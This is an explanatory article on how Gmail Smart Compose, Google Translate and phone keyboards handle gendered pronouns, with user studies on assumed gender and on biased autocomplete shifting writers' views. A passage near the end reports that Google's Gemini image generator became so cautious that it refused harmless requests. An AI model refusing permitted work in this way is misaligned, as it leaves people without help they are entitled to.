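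Agolo's software could search a finished document, but Smart Compose has to make its suggestion while the user is still typing, and the user may not have written the sentence that shows which pronoun is right. A database of prominent employees would also leave out most of the people in private emails, and it couldn't identify an investor the email doesn't name.

### Offering both genders

Google took a different approach in Google Translate about ten days after Dave's report on Smart Compose. Until then, Translate had offered a single translation. According to Slator, a translation industry news site, Translate tended to choose masculine forms for words like "doctor" and feminine ones for words like "nurse".

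In December 2018, Google Translate began showing both a masculine and a feminine form for some single words, such as "surgeon", translated from English into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish. It also began to offer two English versions of some Turkish sentences. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", so "O bir doktor" produced both "She is a doctor" and "He is a doctor".

Handling full sentences required large changes to Google's translation system. Google trained it to recognise sentences that didn't specify a gender and added gender labels to its training data so that it could produce a masculine or feminine version on request. A last step filtered out unsuitable translations. Google said the system could produce both versions 99% of the time.

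That figure didn't cover the many sentences for which Translate still gave only one answer. Eva Vanmassenhove, then a machine translation researcher at Dublin City University, told Slator that translating from English was harder. In French and Spanish, Translate still made "I am a nurse" feminine and "I am a surgeon" masculine. The results could also be erratic. In Spanish, Translate used the masculine for "I am beautiful" but the feminine for "I am a beautiful surgeon".

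Vanmassenhove also raised the case of a search engine or selection program that uses machine translation internally. If the translation makes a neutral job title masculine, the program could miss suitable candidates. Offering two versions helps only if a person can see them and choose, or if the program is built to use both.

In June 2019, Android's keyboard suggested words of more than one gender when a user began a pronoun with "h". *Android*, an entry in Microsoft's library of design examples, describes a screen captured that month and presents the suggestions as a way to reduce social bias. One screen can't show how consistently the keyboard did this or whether users noticed.

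### Why two options suit a keyboard better than Gmail

A phone keyboard usually has a bar with room for up to three words, so adding "her" beside "him" doesn't change how the user works. Google Translate has room for a second line, and its users have asked for a translation, so leaving the box empty wouldn't help them. With two versions, they can see that there is a choice of gender, which they may not know enough of the other language to notice from one.

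Smart Compose shows a single phrase inside the user's sentence. A second phrase would need its own place on the screen and a key other than Tab to accept it, and the user would have to compare the two before carrying on. Designers have traditionally avoided longer suggestions because reading and selecting them can take more time than typing, according to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023).

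Choosing between two versions of "Do you want to meet him?" might still save time, because the whole question has 24 characters. But if the user has already typed "Do you want to meet", the choice is only between "him" and "her", and typing three letters is probably just as quick. Suggestions appear so often that even brief interruptions would add up.

Smart Compose could instead have stopped before the pronoun. "Do you want to meet" is 19 of the 24 characters in "Do you want to meet him?" and doesn't require guessing the investor's gender. Google hasn't said whether it tried this.

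### How people react to a guessed pronoun

Automated Insights made software that generated text. Its director of data science, Nick Haynes, told Deseret News that misgendering could "quickly erode a user's trust" in a whole product. Research on suggested email replies partly supports this concern, although many people don't object when a reply assumes a gender.

For *I Can't Reply with That* (2021), Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues first interviewed 15 employees of a large technology company, one of whom called it "problematic" to assume someone's gender. The researchers then prepared 132 short exchanges, each an email and a reply that might cause trouble. They varied who had sent the email, such as a friend or a supervisor, and whether it had a greeting and a closing. They collected 9,504 ratings from 259 people in North America.

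In one exchange, the sender was about to visit the doctor and the reply was "Let me know what he says." Participants generally rated replies like this well for qualities such as politeness and appropriateness. They were also more willing to send these replies unchanged than rude or confusing ones.

The participants' comments were less favourable. Participants could rewrite each reply and explain why, and more than 80 explanations showed concern about an assumed gender. One participant changed "she" to "they" because the person's gender was unknown.

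Those objections made up only about 4% of the 1,885 explanations, but most of the exchanges concerned other faults. A company could easily miss them if it judged its suggestions only by how often people used them. Robertson and colleagues acknowledged, though, that people may be more sensitive to such faults in a study than when writing their own emails.

A name gives a system more evidence of a person's gender than a job title does, but people disagree about whether the system should use it. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023), Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues ran five experiments with 491 participants in the United States. In one experiment, messages mentioned people with names such as Annie, Tony and Kalen. Participants compared a plain reply with an alternative that sometimes added "he", "she" or "they", and said which they would use.

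In that experiment, 39.3% of participants thought a system should never infer gender from a name. Most of the others answered "sometimes". In another experiment, some participants said names were a less certain guide to gender than words like "Mom" and "Dad". But participants preferred the stereotypical pronoun almost as often for Michael and Jennifer (41.1%) as for parents (43.9%).

Some people also objected to neutral pronouns. When a suggested reply congratulated Kalen with "I'm so happy for him!", one participant changed "him" to "them". When another reply referred to Kalen as "them", a participant removed the pronoun and complained that it didn't sound like proper grammar. The researchers found that people often judged replies with "they" to be incoherent. LinkedIn's method avoids a wrong guess, but some users will see its neutral wording as a mistake.

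In the experiment with names, participants sometimes saw replies that wrongly treated the sender as a parent. When they found such a reply unusable, they wanted the system to hide it 80.7% of the time. These errors concerned family relationships rather than pronouns, but the result shows that people sometimes prefer no suggestion to a bad one.

Two of the three reply systems that Lucy and colleagues studied also avoided gendered pronouns. The researchers found that some systems offered no replies to messages containing most country names, which could give some groups a worse service. Google's pronoun block carries less of this risk because it withholds both "he" and "she".

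### Whether suggestions change what people write or think

A suggestion may affect its user even if it misgenders nobody. Jakesch and colleagues tested this by asking 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others received grey suggestions, much like those in Smart Compose, from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side.

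People shown suggestions that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it was good for society as people who wrote without suggestions. Suggestions critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had seen favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had seen none.

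The same research group published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported that more than 2,500 people took part, writing about subjects such as the death penalty. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. People who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted toward the AI's position.

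An earlier version of the study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reported that the suggestions influenced people more than the same material shown as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

Neither study tested pronouns. Unlike a sentence about the death penalty, "him" can't give the reader a reason to change their mind. The results make it plausible that a suggestion can influence someone who ignores it, but they don't show that seeing "him" after "investor" changes anyone's view of investors.

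Baumler and Daumé tested gendered suggestions, including pronouns and names, in the phone-keyboard experiment described in the previous section. Participants wrote about a new president as well as about doctors. Without suggestions, they made the president a man 14.67 times as often as a woman. When the suggestions always made the president a woman, the ratio fell to 2.38. Suggestions that made the president a man had no significant effect, as in the stories about doctors.

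Participants who described their English as elementary replaced fewer suggested words than any other group. People still learning English might therefore be more likely to leave a wrong pronoun in an email, but the experiment used invented characters and couldn't test this.

The results also suggest that suggesting men and women equally often wouldn't produce equal numbers of each in the stories. In 2023, 26.3% of detectives in the United States were women. Baumler and Daumé estimated that if a keyboard suggested women at that rate, only 17.7% of the detectives in the finished stories would be women. To reach 26.3%, it would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time.

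These estimates assume that each writer sees suggestions for only one gender. Baumler and Daumé didn't test "he" and "she" side by side, which is closer to what Android's keyboard offered, but they suspected that "she" would have even less influence that way. Its weaker influence matters if the aim is to make fiction less stereotyped. In an email about a real person, the writer needs the correct pronoun, and a keyboard that offers both includes it.

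Tuning a model to avoid stereotypes can cause other errors. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned its Gemini image generator to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as some historical scenes. The model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Google stopped it from generating images of people while working on the problem.

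### What Gmail offers now

According to Google, Smart Compose now adapts its suggestions to the way each user normally writes, unless the user turns this off.

Personalisation could help if a user's earlier emails showed which pronoun a colleague uses, but Google's help page describes it only as a way to preserve the user's writing style. Personalisation also couldn't identify the gender of an investor the user had never mentioned. Robertson and colleagues warned that personalised suggestions could reinforce habits linked to gender, such as more cautious wording among women.

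One participant in the study by Lucy and colleagues proposed a menu for choosing between "him", "her" and "them". Google's help page lists no such setting, though users can send feedback about a suggestion.

Whether the pronoun block still applies is unclear. Robertson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Gmail was "currently suppressing" suggestions with gendered pronouns, but they cited another source for this and didn't report a test of their own.

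A complete block would be harder to apply to Help me write, Gmail's newer drafting tool. Smart Compose can withhold a few words and leave the user to type them, but a finished draft about someone has to refer to that person somehow. If the user's instructions mention "my sister", the tool has enough information to write "she". If they mention only "an investor", it has to repeat the noun, use "they" or guess the gender.
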